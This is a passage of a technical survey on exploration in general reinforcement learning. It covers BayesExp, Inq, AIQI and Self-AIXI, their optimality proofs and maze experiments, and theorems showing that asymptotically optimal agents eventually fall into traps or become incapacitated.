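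Suppose the prior has finite entropy, the true environment μ has positive prior weight, and the agent always follows the plan with the highest expected information gain over its whole future. The proof has three steps.

First, the gain still available tends to zero. Its expected value after step t is the total expected gain minus the expected gain up to that step. This difference shrinks to zero because the total is finite. The available gain also never rises in expectation from one step to the next, so it tends to zero with probability one under ξ. Because ξ dominates μ, it also tends to zero with probability one in the real environment.

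Second, no other plan can offer more information than the agent's own. For any plan π after a history h, the expected gain is

Σ_ν w(ν | h) · KL(ν^π, ξ^π | h),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecasts of ν and of the mixture if the agent follows π. This sum must tend to zero for every plan at once.

Third, no term of the sum is negative, and one term is w(μ | h) · KL(μ^π, ξ^π | h). The true environment's weight does not converge to zero, so the divergence between the true forecast and the mixture's forecast must converge to zero as the sum does. If the remaining gain is 0.001 bits and the true environment has a weight of 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.01 bits for every plan. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance between the two forecasts is then at most about 0.06.

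This bound does not depend on how long or unusual the plan is, unlike the guarantee for an agent that relies on random lever pulls. The forecasts still cover only what the agent could do from its current position. If it has gone through a door that locks behind it, it may never learn what was in the room it left.

AIXI's usual prior, with weights proportional to 2^−K(ν), does not satisfy the finite-entropy condition because the class contains too many environments with long descriptions. Weights proportional to 2^−1.1K(ν) fall slightly faster and have finite entropy. Leike notes that discounting future information can also keep the expected gain finite.

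Orseau and colleagues also show that the agent avoids actions leading to inescapable traps, because an agent stuck where nothing changes can learn nothing more. But it is not cautious about reward. A place with zero reward and plenty to discover is as attractive to it as any other with as much to discover.

The agent also values trivia. Suppose the environment contains a book of a million fixed but unknown bits, and reading one bit takes one step. If every possible text is equally likely, the agent gains 1 bit of information per step. Unlike the result of a future coin flip, the text is part of the environment, and different hypotheses predict different texts. The agent could therefore spend a million steps reading a book that has no effect on any reward.

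### BayesExp

A simple way to turn this knowledge into reward is to seek information until some step t and act Bayes-optimally from then on. Leike points out that the agent cannot tell when to switch, because it would need to know the true environment to check that its Bayes-optimal policy had become good enough. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which he introduced in the 2013 thesis *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, instead bases the decision on a quantity the agent can calculate from its own beliefs. In Leike's version, the agent has a sequence of thresholds ε_t that decreases to zero. At step t, it

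1. calculates the highest expected information gain that any policy offers over the next H_t(ε_t) steps,
2. follows that policy for all H_t(ε_t) steps if the gain exceeds ε_t, and
3. otherwise takes one Bayes-optimal action.

In the two-lever example, the Bayes-optimal agent settled on the left lever while its weights were 0.9 on "plain" and 0.1 on "jackpot". Pulling the right lever once would reveal which is true, an expected information gain of 0.469 bits. BayesExp therefore pulls the right lever when its threshold drops below 0.469 bits, and discovers that the lever pays every time.

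The threshold has to keep shrinking because a small chance of a better option offers only a little information. In the earlier example with an unknown date, the Bayes-optimal agent never tried again after a failed trial at step 100. If BayesExp had not tried again by step 1,000, the probability that the date had arrived would be about 0.9%, and a trial would be expected to yield about 0.072 bits of information. This is above the step-1,000 threshold of 0.032 given by ε_t = 1/√t, so BayesExp would start exploring again.

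### Why BayesExp is weakly optimal

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if the horizon never shrinks as t grows and H_t(ε_t)/ε_t grows more slowly than t. The argument is simplest when the prior has finite entropy, and a designer can choose such a prior for any countable class.

The exploration bursts must take up a vanishing share of the agent's time. Add up the information that the agent expects from each burst when it begins. The expected value of this sum is at most the entropy of the prior, so with probability one the sum is some finite number S. Every burst that starts by step t contributes more than ε_t, so there are at most S/ε_t of them, and none is longer than H_t(ε_t). The agent therefore starts at most

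S · H_t(ε_t)/ε_t

steps of exploration by step t, which is a vanishing share of t under Lattimore's condition.

With γ = 0.9, ε_t = 1/√t and S = 1.23, exploration takes up at most about 8% of the agent's first 1,000,000 steps and at most about 0.14% of its first 10 billion.

At the remaining steps, no policy offers more than ε_t bits of information over the horizon. By the same reasoning as for the knowledge-seeking agent, the mixture then estimates the value of every policy almost correctly. If each estimate is off by at most δ, the Bayes-optimal policy is within 2δ of the optimum, because its estimated value is at least as high as that of the truly optimal policy. With ε_t = 0.0001 and a weight of 0.1 on the true environment, 2δ is about 0.04.

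However, BayesExp's value can drop even before a burst begins, because the burst will interrupt the Bayes-optimal policy. This matters only at steps where a burst is likely within the next horizon. If these made up a fixed fraction of all steps, bursts would occur more often than the limit allows, so these losses also vanish on average.

The proof fails if the horizon grows as fast as time. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)) and a threshold of 0.01, a burst that starts at step 1,000 lasts 99,000 steps. When it ends, it has taken up 99% of the agent's steps so far, and a later burst can do the same. If the horizon grows more slowly than t, the thresholds can always fall slowly enough to meet Lattimore's condition.

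If its discount weights are computable, BayesExp cannot be strongly optimal in all computable environments, because it can be run as a deterministic policy. Inq avoids this limit by exploring at random. Cohen and colleagues warn that an agent that explores enough to become asymptotically optimal may destroy or incapacitate itself.

The book example shows how slow weak optimality can be in practice. With ε_t = 1/√t, the information value of the unread text is far above the threshold during the first million steps, so BayesExp may keep reading and earn no reward. A Thompson sampler would ignore the book, just as it ignores the useful sign.

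### A limit on mistakes in finite classes

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) gives BayesExp a different trigger for a finite class of K environments. The agent considers the Bayes-optimal policy and the best policy for each remaining environment. For each policy, it calculates the total variation distance between each environment's forecast and the mixture's forecast over one horizon. If the largest distance is more than a quarter of the optimality gap the designer will accept, on the 0-to-1 scale, the agent spends one horizon following the policy that gave that distance. Otherwise it takes one Bayes-optimal step.

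The agent keeps a counter for each environment and adds to it the square of that environment's distance from the mixture. It removes an environment when the counter exceeds ln(4K/δ²), where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the agent never removes the true environment, because the mixture approaches it quickly enough to keep its counter within the limit.

Suppose K = 10, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and the acceptable gap is 0.1. A burst begins when some distance exceeds 0.025, so it adds at least 0.000625 to one counter. Each counter's limit is about 9.7, which allows about 155,000 bursts across the ten environments. Including steps when a burst is likely soon, the theorem allows about 185 million steps with a gap above 0.1. The formula for MERL, the earlier algorithm for finite classes, allows more than 10 trillion. MERL compares only rewards and removes environments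 in discrete stages, whereas BayesExp also uses observations and adds to its counters after every step or burst.

Lattimore and Hutter also show that, in the worst case, no algorithm can improve on the new limit by more than one logarithmic factor. In their example, a risky action is slightly better than a safe one until an unknown date and slightly worse afterwards. There are K possible dates. The safe action reveals nothing about whether the date has passed, so the agent has to test the risky action again in each period.

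The limit on BayesExp's bad steps is much lower when the environments are easy to tell apart. For example, an agent that cares only about the next reward might face ten slot machines, one of which pays on half of its pulls. With δ = 0.05, the limit is about 30,000 bad steps if the other nine machines pay on 40% of pulls, and about 1,900 if they pay on 10%.

### Experiments in small mazes

Aslanides and colleagues tested approximate versions of several of these agents in the same mazes as the shortest-description agent. Most mazes had 10 by 10 tiles and one dispenser, which gave a reward of 100 on 75% of the steps the agent spent there. The agent lost 1 for moving over an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. It observed only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so it couldn't see the dispenser.

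Each agent used one of two models. In the first, the agent knew the layout and was uncertain only about the dispenser's location, which left at most 100 hypotheses. In the second, it was uncertain about the contents of each tile separately, including how often any dispenser there would give a reward. This model did not list complete mazes, because even a 6-by-6 grid with two tile types has about 70 billion possible layouts.

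Exact planning was impossible, so the agents sampled possible futures, usually 600 per decision and only six steps ahead. With the discount factor of 0.99, those six steps carry about 6% of the total discount weight, so the experiments tested very short-sighted versions of the agents. Each average came from 50 runs.

The knowledge-seeking agents behaved much as the theory predicts. Under the first model, they had nothing more to learn once they found the dispenser. Its random rewards were then the only source of entropy, at 0.811 bits per step, so the Shannon and Square agents stayed there. The information-seeking agent wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze. Under the second model, the information-seeking agent explored far more than the other two. In one run, it found the dispenser early, moved on, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440.

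That agent kept gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because it was still refining its estimates of how often they gave a reward. When an unknown probability has a smooth prior, another visit after the first n provides roughly 0.7/n bits, and the sum of these gains grows without limit. The finite-entropy argument therefore doesn't cover this model.

The approximate Bayes-optimal agent, one of the reward-seeking agents, did much better with the second model than with the first, because it had more to learn and was less likely to get stuck. With either model, it had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150. In one run in a larger 20-by-20 maze, the agent settled on a poor dispenser without finding a better one.

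Thompson sampling earned less reward than the Bayes-optimal agent, and its results varied widely. Under each hypothesis it sampled, the agent's plan was to go to one tile and wait there, which is an inefficient way to search. If that tile was more than six steps away, the agent didn't plan far enough ahead to find any reward. The difference narrowed when both agents planned ten steps ahead and had 100 milliseconds per decision, because planning for one sampled environment takes less computation than planning for the whole mixture.

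Aslanides and colleagues describe BayesExp but report no score for it. Their experiments used the six-step planning limit in place of the effective horizon, so BayesExp's bursts of exploration would have been far shorter than those in Lattimore's theorem.

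## Can an agent become optimal with probability one?

Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner) and AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction) decide at random at each step whether to explore, which avoids the drops in value caused by BayesExp's long bursts of exploration. Inq explores less and less over time, and its optimality gap goes to zero with probability one. AIQI never stops exploring, so its gap does not go to zero, but with probability one it eventually stays below a margin that the designer can make as small as they like.

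### How Inq decides when to explore

Cohen and colleagues built Inq around *expeditions*. An m-step expedition is a plan for m steps that specifies an action for every sequence of percepts the agent might receive along the way. For each length m, Inq finds the expedition with the highest expected information gain and takes its next step with probability

min{ 1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain },

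where η is a positive constant. If no expedition comes up, Inq takes the Bayes-optimal action.

Inq also considers expeditions that began earlier. A three-step expedition could have begun now, one step ago or two steps ago, and each of these has its own probability. Without the older ones, Inq would only ever take the opening steps of new plans and might have no chance of completing one. There are m possible starting points for length m, so together these expeditions have a probability of at most

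m · 1/(m²(m + 1)) = 1/m − 1/(m + 1).

Summed over all lengths, this is (1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + … = 1, so the probabilities never add up to more than 1. One-step expeditions can take up at most half of Inq's actions, and expeditions of 1,000 steps or more can together take up at most a thousandth.

The earlier problem, in which action 1 becomes the better choice from an unknown date, illustrates the rule. Suppose a trial of action 1 fails at step 1,000. Another trial at the next step has an expected information gain of only about 0.00002 bits, because it would succeed only if the date were exactly step 1,001. If Inq waits until step 2,000, the expected gain is about 0.006 bits. With η = 1, these figures are also the probabilities that Inq takes action 1 as a one-step expedition. The probabilities are small, but over those 1,000 steps they give Inq at least a 97% chance of trying action 1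 again, whereas the Bayes-optimal agent never does.

### Why Inq does not commit to an expedition

To complete an m-step expedition, Inq has to choose it at random m times in a row. The chance of this is at most 1/144 for a two-step expedition and 1/46,656 for a three-step one. Cohen and colleagues concede that this may seem inefficient, but if an agent were committed to long expeditions, its value would plummet infinitely often.

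In the corridor where Thompson sampling fails, a Thompson sampler always walks on to the locked door. If Inq walks on with probability 0.001, it still reaches the door from time to time, but the mistake lowers its value in the corridor by only a thousandth as much.

### Why Inq's gap goes to zero

As for the knowledge-seeking agent, the proof needs a prior with finite entropy. Let ρ be the probability of starting the best m-step expedition at some step. The expedition keeps this probability throughout, so Inq completes it with probability at least ρ^m. Its expected information gain is at least ρ/η, by the definition of ρ. Inq can therefore expect to gain at least ρ^(m+1)/η over the next m steps. Adding this up over the agent's whole life, and allowing for overlapping expeditions, gives

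E[ sum of ρ^(m+1) over all steps ] ≤ m · η · Ent(w) / w(μ),

where Ent(w) is again the entropy of the prior. A sum with a finite expected value is finite with probability one, so ρ must tend to zero.

In the two-lever example, the prior has an entropy of 1.23 bits and gives the true environment a weight of 0.05. With η = 1, the probability of a one-step expedition exceeds 0.1 on an average of at most about 2,500 steps. For three-step expeditions and a threshold of 0.01, the bound rises to more than 7 billion steps. An actual run would settle far sooner, so the bound is too loose to be a useful guide to speed.

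The total probability of exploring also tends to zero. Expeditions longer than some large M have a combined probability below 1/M at every step. There are only finitely many shorter expeditions, so their combined probability tends to zero as their individual probabilities do.

Inq's forecasts become accurate as its exploration probability ρ goes to zero. The cap on ρ, 1/(m²(m + 1)), is fixed for each m, so ρ can go to zero only if the information gain does. By the same argument as for the knowledge-seeking agent, the mixture's forecasts must then approach the truth for every plan of length m, including plans Inq never carries out.

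At γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99% of the discount weight. Once the forecasts for 44-step plans are close enough to the truth, the Bayes-optimal policy's value is within 0.04 of the optimum. If Inq's exploration probability also stays below 0.0001 at each of those steps, Inq departs from that policy with probability at most 0.44%, so its own value is less than 0.045 below the optimum. The same argument works for any smaller margin.

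### The horizon condition and a test in mazes

This argument requires a bounded effective horizon, as with geometric discounting, because the forecasts become accurate for each fixed length but not necessarily for a length that keeps growing. With the weights 1/(t(t + 1)), an agent at step 1,000 looks 99,000 steps ahead. Inq would start an expedition of that length with a probability of at most about 10^−15, and would then have to choose it again at every remaining step. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, but leave the question open.

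They also tested an approximate, computable version of Inq in the kind of maze Aslanides and colleagues used, with η = 1 and the same six-step planning limit. Averaged over 50 runs, Inq did about as well as BayesExp and Thompson sampling in 10-by-10-tile mazes. In 20-by-20 mazes, it matched BayesExp and beat Thompson sampling, probably because the planning limit handicaps Thompson sampling more in a larger maze, whereas Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit new tiles.

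The result is mildly encouraging, but these mazes don't test what sets Inq apart, because exploring them well only requires visiting new tiles and the six-step limit ruled out long expeditions.

### AIQI predicts its own returns

Inq needs a model of its environment to calculate information gain and to plan. Kim and Lee introduced AIQI, which has neither a model nor a planner. For each action it could take now, AIQI predicts its *return*, the discounted sum of the rewards it will receive from a given step on. With probability τ it picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest predicted return.

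The predictor is a Bayesian mixture that learns from past returns. To keep the task finite, AIQI counts only the next H rewards in each return and rounds the return down to one of M levels. The return from the previous step depends on rewards that have not arrived yet, so Kim and Lee insert a return into the history only once every N steps, where N is at least H.

Suppose H = 3 and N = 5. To predict the return at step 12, AIQI uses a copy of its history with the returns from steps 2 and 7 inserted. The return from step 7 depends on the rewards at steps 7, 8 and 9, which the agent has already seen. At step 13, AIQI uses the returns from steps 3 and 8, so it needs five predictors, one for each position in the cycle.

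For prediction alone, N = H would be enough. The proof requires a longer period because it involves AIQI's predictions after various possible continuations. With N = 5, all the returns that AIQI will use at steps 11 and 12 are already complete at step 10, so its predictions up to two steps ahead don't depend on unfinished returns.

### A predictor that contains its own agent

The theorem also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the predictor's class of hypotheses must include the true distribution of AIQI's returns. But those returns depend on AIQI's actions, which depend on the predictor, so the class must include a description of an agent that uses a mixture over that same class.

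*Reflective oracles* can provide such a class. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability above p?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom prevents contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer randomly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses a fixed-point theorem to prove that consistent oracles exist for programs with any finite set of outputs, and reports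 that some are limit-computable.

A program with access to the oracle can find another program's output probabilities by asking the oracle about one threshold after another. If the predictor's class contains everything such programs can estimate, then AIQI's own policy is one of these programs, and the class contains the distribution of its returns. This requires that AIQI break exact ties at random and that such programs can estimate the environment, as they can every computable environment.

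In games, this solution assumes that all players use the same oracle, which the 2025 paper acknowledges is hard to justify. This assumption is easier to accept for an agent that only has to predict itself.

### The constants for a gap of 0.1

Kim and Lee prove that, with a grain of truth, AIQI's gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability one if

- τ is at most ε(1 − γ)/10,
- M is at least 10/(ε(1 − γ)),
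- H is long enough that the rewards after it carry at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the discount weight, and
- N is at least H + ln(ε/5)/ln γ.

For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this means a random action on at most one step in 1,000, at least 1,000 return levels, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of at least 104 steps. With these settings, five sources of error each contribute at most 0.02 to the final gap:

| Source of error | What limits it |
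|---|---|
| Rewards left out of the predicted return | H = 66 |
| Rounding of returns | M = 1,000 |
| Random actions | τ = 0.001 |
| Steps beyond those the proof examines | N = 104 |
| Remaining errors in the predictor | More experience |

AIQI compares only its possible next actions, so it isn't obvious that it can find a good long plan. The proof starts from its *one-step shortfall*, the most it could gain by changing its next action and then behaving as usual. AIQI's full gap from optimal is at most this shortfall plus γ times the expected gap one step later, after an action chosen in the proof. With γ = 0.9, applying this bound 39 times leaves a remainder of 0.9^39, or about 0.016, plus the shortfalls along the way, so the full gap is small if every shortfall is small.

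### Why a constant rate is enough, and what it costs

The shortfalls must be small even along paths that AIQI hardly ever takes. On-policy learning alone does not ensure this, but adding random actions does. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes each action with probability at least 0.0005, whatever has happened so far. It therefore has some fixed positive chance of carrying out any 39-step plan, so if its on-policy prediction errors go to zero, its errors about such a plan must too.

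An agent that explores at a constant rate has the same chance of taking each opportunity, so if opportunities keep coming, it takes infinitely many of them with probability one. If the rate shrinks toward zero, that chance has no positive lower bound, and the agent can miss rare opportunities, such as a door that opens only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. Cohen and colleagues raised this problem in 2020.

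The agent may still wait a very long time. If it tries that door with probability 0.0005 at each opening, it needs 2,000 openings on average, and the 2,000th comes at a step whose number has more than 600 digits. The proof also requires extremely accurate predictions. With the constants above and two actions, the total variation distance between the predicted and true futures must fall below about 5 × 10^−130 before the bound takes effect.

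The random actions also permanently reduce the agent's reward. If each wrong press loses only one step's reward of 1, AIQI's gap stays at about 0.0005. If a wrong press cancels the reward for ten steps, the gap is about 0.003 whenever the agent is receiving the reward. A smaller τ reduces this loss but makes learning harder, since halving τ makes the required distance about 550 billion times smaller. Inq avoids the permanent loss because its exploration fades, but it has to calculate how much it would learn from every expedition.

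### Self-AIXI and its repair

AIQI grew out of Self-AIXI, which also replaces planning with prediction. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues introduced Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). The agent has the usual mixture over environments and a second mixture over policies, which it uses to predict its own actions. At each step it takes the action that would be best if it then behaved as it predicts it will. Each choice is at least as good as the predicted behaviour, and the agent updates its policy mixture on that choice, so improvements can build on one another. In experiments with approximate versions, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

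Catt and colleagues aimed to show that Self-AIXI's value approaches AIXI's in expectation. Even if it does, Self-AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, since AIXI isn't. Their proof also assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is in its class of policies and that the agent is "sensible off-policy", a condition they conjecture holds except in some exotic cases.

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objected that the 2023 paper gives no example of a class that satisfies the first assumption, and that the second "essentially assumes the conclusion". Reflective oracles resolve the first objection. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* constructs a suitable class of policies, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives its own variant, called a reflective universal inductor.

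The second objection is more serious, and Wyeth illustrates it with an agent on an island that could swim to a better one. Suppose staying gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Jumping into the water gives 0 for one step, then 1 at every later step if the agent swims and 0 if it sinks. The agent would certainly choose to swim once it was in the water, but its self-model gives swimming a probability of only 0.5. At γ = 0.9, it values jumping at 0.45 and staying at 0.5, so it stays and never learns that it would have swum. Jumping and then swimming would have been worth 0.9.

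Catt and colleagues' condition compares how far the agent's behaviour falls short of the best possible after different actions. The shortfall after the worst action must be less than 1/γ (about 1.11 here) times the shortfall after the action the agent takes. Under the self-model, the shortfall is 0.5 after jumping and 0.4 after staying, a ratio of 1.25, so the condition fails. In this example, the ratio exceeds 1/γ exactly when the agent refuses to jump, which supports Wyeth's complaint.

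Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one, that the agent is nearly certain it will keep following its own rule. But a note in the post says the resulting theorem is broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take.

In 2026, Kim and Lee repaired the convergence result by making Self-AIXI take a random action with probability τ, as AIQI does. With τ = 0.001, the agent on the island jumps by chance after about 2,000 steps on average and then almost certainly swims. Random actions give the self-model evidence about situations the agent would otherwise avoid. Kim and Lee prove that the gap eventually stays within a margin that depends on τ. Their proof doesn't need the off-policy condition, but it still requires the policy to be in its own class. The guarantee is stronger than the one the original proof was meant to give, because the agent approaches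 the true optimum and not just AIXI's performance.

### Learning from another agent's record

AIQI's guarantee covers only histories that AIQI produced itself. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail when it takes over from another policy, even where some policy would satisfy the condition in Hutter's self-optimising theorem.

The paper's example uses short episodes with a reward only at the end. Suppose an episode has four presses. Four left presses earn 1, an episode that starts with a right press earns 0.3, and one that starts with left but later switches earns 0. The previous agent often started with left but completed the sequence in only 15% of those episodes. From this record, AIQI learns that starting with left earns 0.15 on average, so it prefers to start with right. The prediction is correct for the previous agent, but AIQI could have earned 1 by pressing left four times. An agent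 that used the same record to model the environment could work this out by planning.

Kim and Lee also compared a computable version of AIQI with an approximation of AIXI in a biased game of rock-paper-scissors, a simplified poker game and a 4-by-4 grid. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, mainly because it doesn't have to search through possible futures. The test was far from the theorem's conditions, with horizons of 2 to 12 steps, at most 13 return levels and a long-run exploration rate of 1%. The AIXI approximation can reach optimal performance in these games with orders of magnitude more computation.

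## What does exploration cost when mistakes cannot be undone?

Inq and AIQI never rule out another experiment, and so far their exploration has only lost them steps. But if a single wrong action can shut the agent out of reward forever, the same exploration can lead it to take that action.

### When the agent can recover

In a general environment, an agent's regret after m steps is the highest expected total undiscounted reward that any policy could achieve, minus the expected total for the agent's own policy. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than m, which means the average regret per step tends to zero.

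Asymptotic optimality does not ensure this, because it judges the agent only from its current position. Leike and colleagues therefore add a condition on the environment called *recoverability*. Let one agent follow the optimal policy π∗ from the start, and let another follow any policy π until step t and then switch to π∗. The environment is recoverable if

sup_π | E^π∗[V∗(h)] − E^π[V∗(h)] | → 0 as t → ∞,

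where h is the history before step t. Even after the worst possible start, switching late regains almost all of the value.

They prove that a policy that is optimal in mean has sublinear regret in any recoverable environment if the discount weights are always positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t. Thompson sampling is optimal in mean, so it has sublinear regret under these conditions.

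The proof combines two comparisons. Late in the run, the agent does nearly as well as possible from its current position. By recoverability, that position is nearly as good as any position another policy could have reached. The agent's expected discounted reward is therefore at most a small ε below that of any rival from some step t₀ on. A lemma converts this into a limit on the undiscounted loss over m steps:

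t₀ + ε(m − t₀ + 1) + H_m(ε) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε).

With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.01 and t₀ = 10,000, the limit for 10 million steps is about 110,000, or 1.1% of the steps. The last term contributes only 45 because the horizon is 44 steps. If the horizon grew in proportion to m, so would that term, and the limit would be useless.

The other two conditions stop the agent from neglecting particular steps. If every even-numbered step had a weight of zero, the agent could waste all of those steps and lose half of the available reward without any optimality gap. Positive weights that alternate ever more sharply between high and low cause the same problem.

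### Why geometric discounting makes recovery hard

Suppose dispenser A gives a reward of 1 per step, dispenser B gives 0.4, and walking between them takes ten unrewarded steps. The agent can always walk from one to the other, so no mistake is permanent in the ordinary sense. But at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking from B to A is worth 0.9^10, or about 0.35, while staying at B is worth 0.4, so an agent at B stays there. Its optimality gap is zero, but its regret grows by 0.6 per step forever.

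This environment is not recoverable under geometric discounting, because losing ten steps matters as much at step 1,000,000 as at step 1. Even the optimal discounted policy has linear regret if it starts at B. With a fixed horizon, an environment is recoverable only if getting back from a mistake takes less and less time as the steps go on.

A growing horizon removes the problem. Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t, which meet all three conditions. With these weights, ten unrewarded steps account for about 5% of the remaining weight at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000, so the agent walks to A. More generally, any finite environment with hidden states is recoverable under a growing horizon if it is *weakly communicating*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, except for states it eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

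An earlier definition does not use discounting. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) calls an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still achievable after any finite sequence of actions. The environment with the two dispensers is recoverable, since a ten-step walk does not affect the long-run average.

The converse of the regret theorem is false. The earlier policy that pulls a worthless arm at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not optimal in mean, but its regret grows only logarithmically. The bandit is recoverable because a pull does not affect later pulls.

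### When the agent cannot recover

In Hutter's heaven and hell example, a wrong first action loses m units of reward over m steps. The right first action differs between the example's two environments, so no policy can avoid linear regret in both. Leike concludes that general reinforcement learning is not "learnable" in the usual sense, which requires an algorithm with guaranteed sublinear regret.

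The agent in hell still counts as asymptotically optimal. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defends this way of counting, which treats the fatal choice as one error instead of m lost rewards. It seems fairer not to blame an agent much for a single decision it had too little information to get right.

That defence is reasonable for a single unlucky choice, but weaker for an agent that repeatedly meets the same danger and keeps testing it. Leike pointed out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. He credits Toby Ord with the formulation that an agent either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues turned this remark into a theorem in 2020.

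### An optimal agent tries everything

The theorem assumes *No Heaven*, meaning that the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below some fixed number less than 1. The agent can still receive rewards of 1 often. For example, if it receives 1 on nine steps out of every ten and 0 on the tenth, its value at γ = 0.9 never exceeds about 0.94. A designer can ensure that the assumption holds by never giving a reward above 0.9 to an agent that considers 1 possible.

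The main lemma is that a strongly optimal agent "tries everything". If a program can recognise a situation from the history and that situation occurs infinitely often, then for any computable deterministic plan and any number m, the agent will, with probability one, follow the plan for m steps from that situation infinitely often.

The simplest plan is a single press of a red button. Suppose that, with positive probability, the agent has endless chances to press it but does so exactly five times. A second environment is identical to the true one until the sixth press, then gives a reward of 1 at that step and forever after. This environment is computable because its program can be written by adding a counter to the true environment's program.

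Until the sixth press, the agent receives the same percepts with the same probabilities in both environments, so it is just as likely to stop after five presses in the second environment as in the true one. In the runs where it stops, the probability that it will ever press again tends to zero, so its value in the second environment approaches its value in the true one. Under the No Heaven assumption, its value in the true environment stays below 1 by some fixed amount. But in the second environment, whenever the agent has a chance to press the button, pressing would give a value of 1. The optimality gap therefore exceeds a fixed amount infinitely often, and the agent is not strongly optimal in the second environment.

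The same argument rules out every other finite number of presses. For a two-step plan, the one-step result shows that the agent takes the first step infinitely often. If it completed the plan only five times, then in an environment that rewards the sixth completion it would come within one step of the reward infinitely often but never take that step, which leads to the same contradiction. Repeating this reasoning extends the result to plans of any fixed length.

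### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues call an event *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps occurring in which a fixed computable plan of k steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, where k and ε > 0 are constant. Otherwise the event *becomes inaccessible*. They prove that if No Heaven holds and the agent is strongly optimal, then with probability one every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

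This follows from the lemma. If the event stays accessible, the agent carries out the relevant plan infinitely often. Infinitely many of these attempts do not overlap, and the event has probability at least ε in each. The chance of avoiding it through n of these attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which tends to zero as n grows.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is eventually destroyed or it loses every recurring opportunity to destroy itself. The paper calls an agent in the second case *incapacitated*. The word suits an autopilot, because one that could no longer crash its plane would have lost most of its control over the plane. It would be odd for a chess program, which never had an opportunity to destroy itself.

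Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. The new result is stronger because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than sublinear regret.

A second theorem covers weakly optimal agents, which can have large gaps at a vanishing share of steps. If an event, even a dangerous one, stays accessible to such an agent at a positive share of steps, it eventually happens. A weakly optimal agent could therefore forever avoid a dangerous door that opens only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on.

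The published proof of this version has a gap for plans longer than one step. It shows that the agent cannot be one step short of the prize at a positive share of steps, then concludes that this happens only finitely often, which does not follow. A direct argument still covers short plans. At γ = 0.9, a plan of seven presses that earns nothing until the last press, and a reward of 1 at every step from then on, would be worth 0.53. An agent with a value of 0.5 cannot regularly neglect such a plan. With eight presses the plan would be worth only 0.48, so the argument no longer applies. The gap probably makes no difference to BayesExp, whose bursts of exploration last for whole horizons. Cohen and colleagues state that BayesExp, Thompson sampling and Inq all try everything, even without the No Heaven assumption.

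### A 1% risk per trial

Suppose each pull of a lever gives a reward of 0.5, while each press of a red button gives no reward and has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. The agent has a 50% chance of surviving 69 presses, a 37% chance of surviving 100, and just under a 1% chance of surviving 459. On average, the button destroys the agent on the hundredth press.

An agent's own experience gives it little warning of fatal risks. If it initially thinks a button is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% risk of death per press, surviving 100 presses raises its probability for "harmless" to 73%. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove more generally that as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of the risk of death on its current course tends to zero, whatever the true risk. It may still expect to die if it does something else.

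How long the agent lasts depends on how often it presses the button. The table compares two agents, one that presses it with probability 1/t at step t and one that presses it with probability 0.0005 at every step.

| Steps so far | Chance of survival, pressing with probability 1/t | Chance of survival, pressing with probability 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 91% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 89% | 61% |
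| 1,000,000 | 87% | 0.7% |

Both agents are destroyed eventually with probability one. But the first has an even chance of surviving until about step 7 × 10^29.

The constant rate is AIQI's minimum probability for each action in the earlier example. The theorem does not apply directly to AIQI, because its small permanent gap keeps it from being fully asymptotically optimal. But the same conclusion follows from Kim and Lee's definition of the agent, since its constant random exploration makes it perform every short sequence of actions infinitely often with probability one. It would press three times in a row at least once every 8 billion steps on average. This argument does not require No Heaven or any assumption about which environments are possible.

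### Does the result need so many possible environments?

Cohen and colleagues present their result as applying to agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance. They use this assumption in the proof to construct an environment that rewards one more try. When environments are noisy, a class of only two can be enough to doom the agent, so a smaller class does not guarantee safety.

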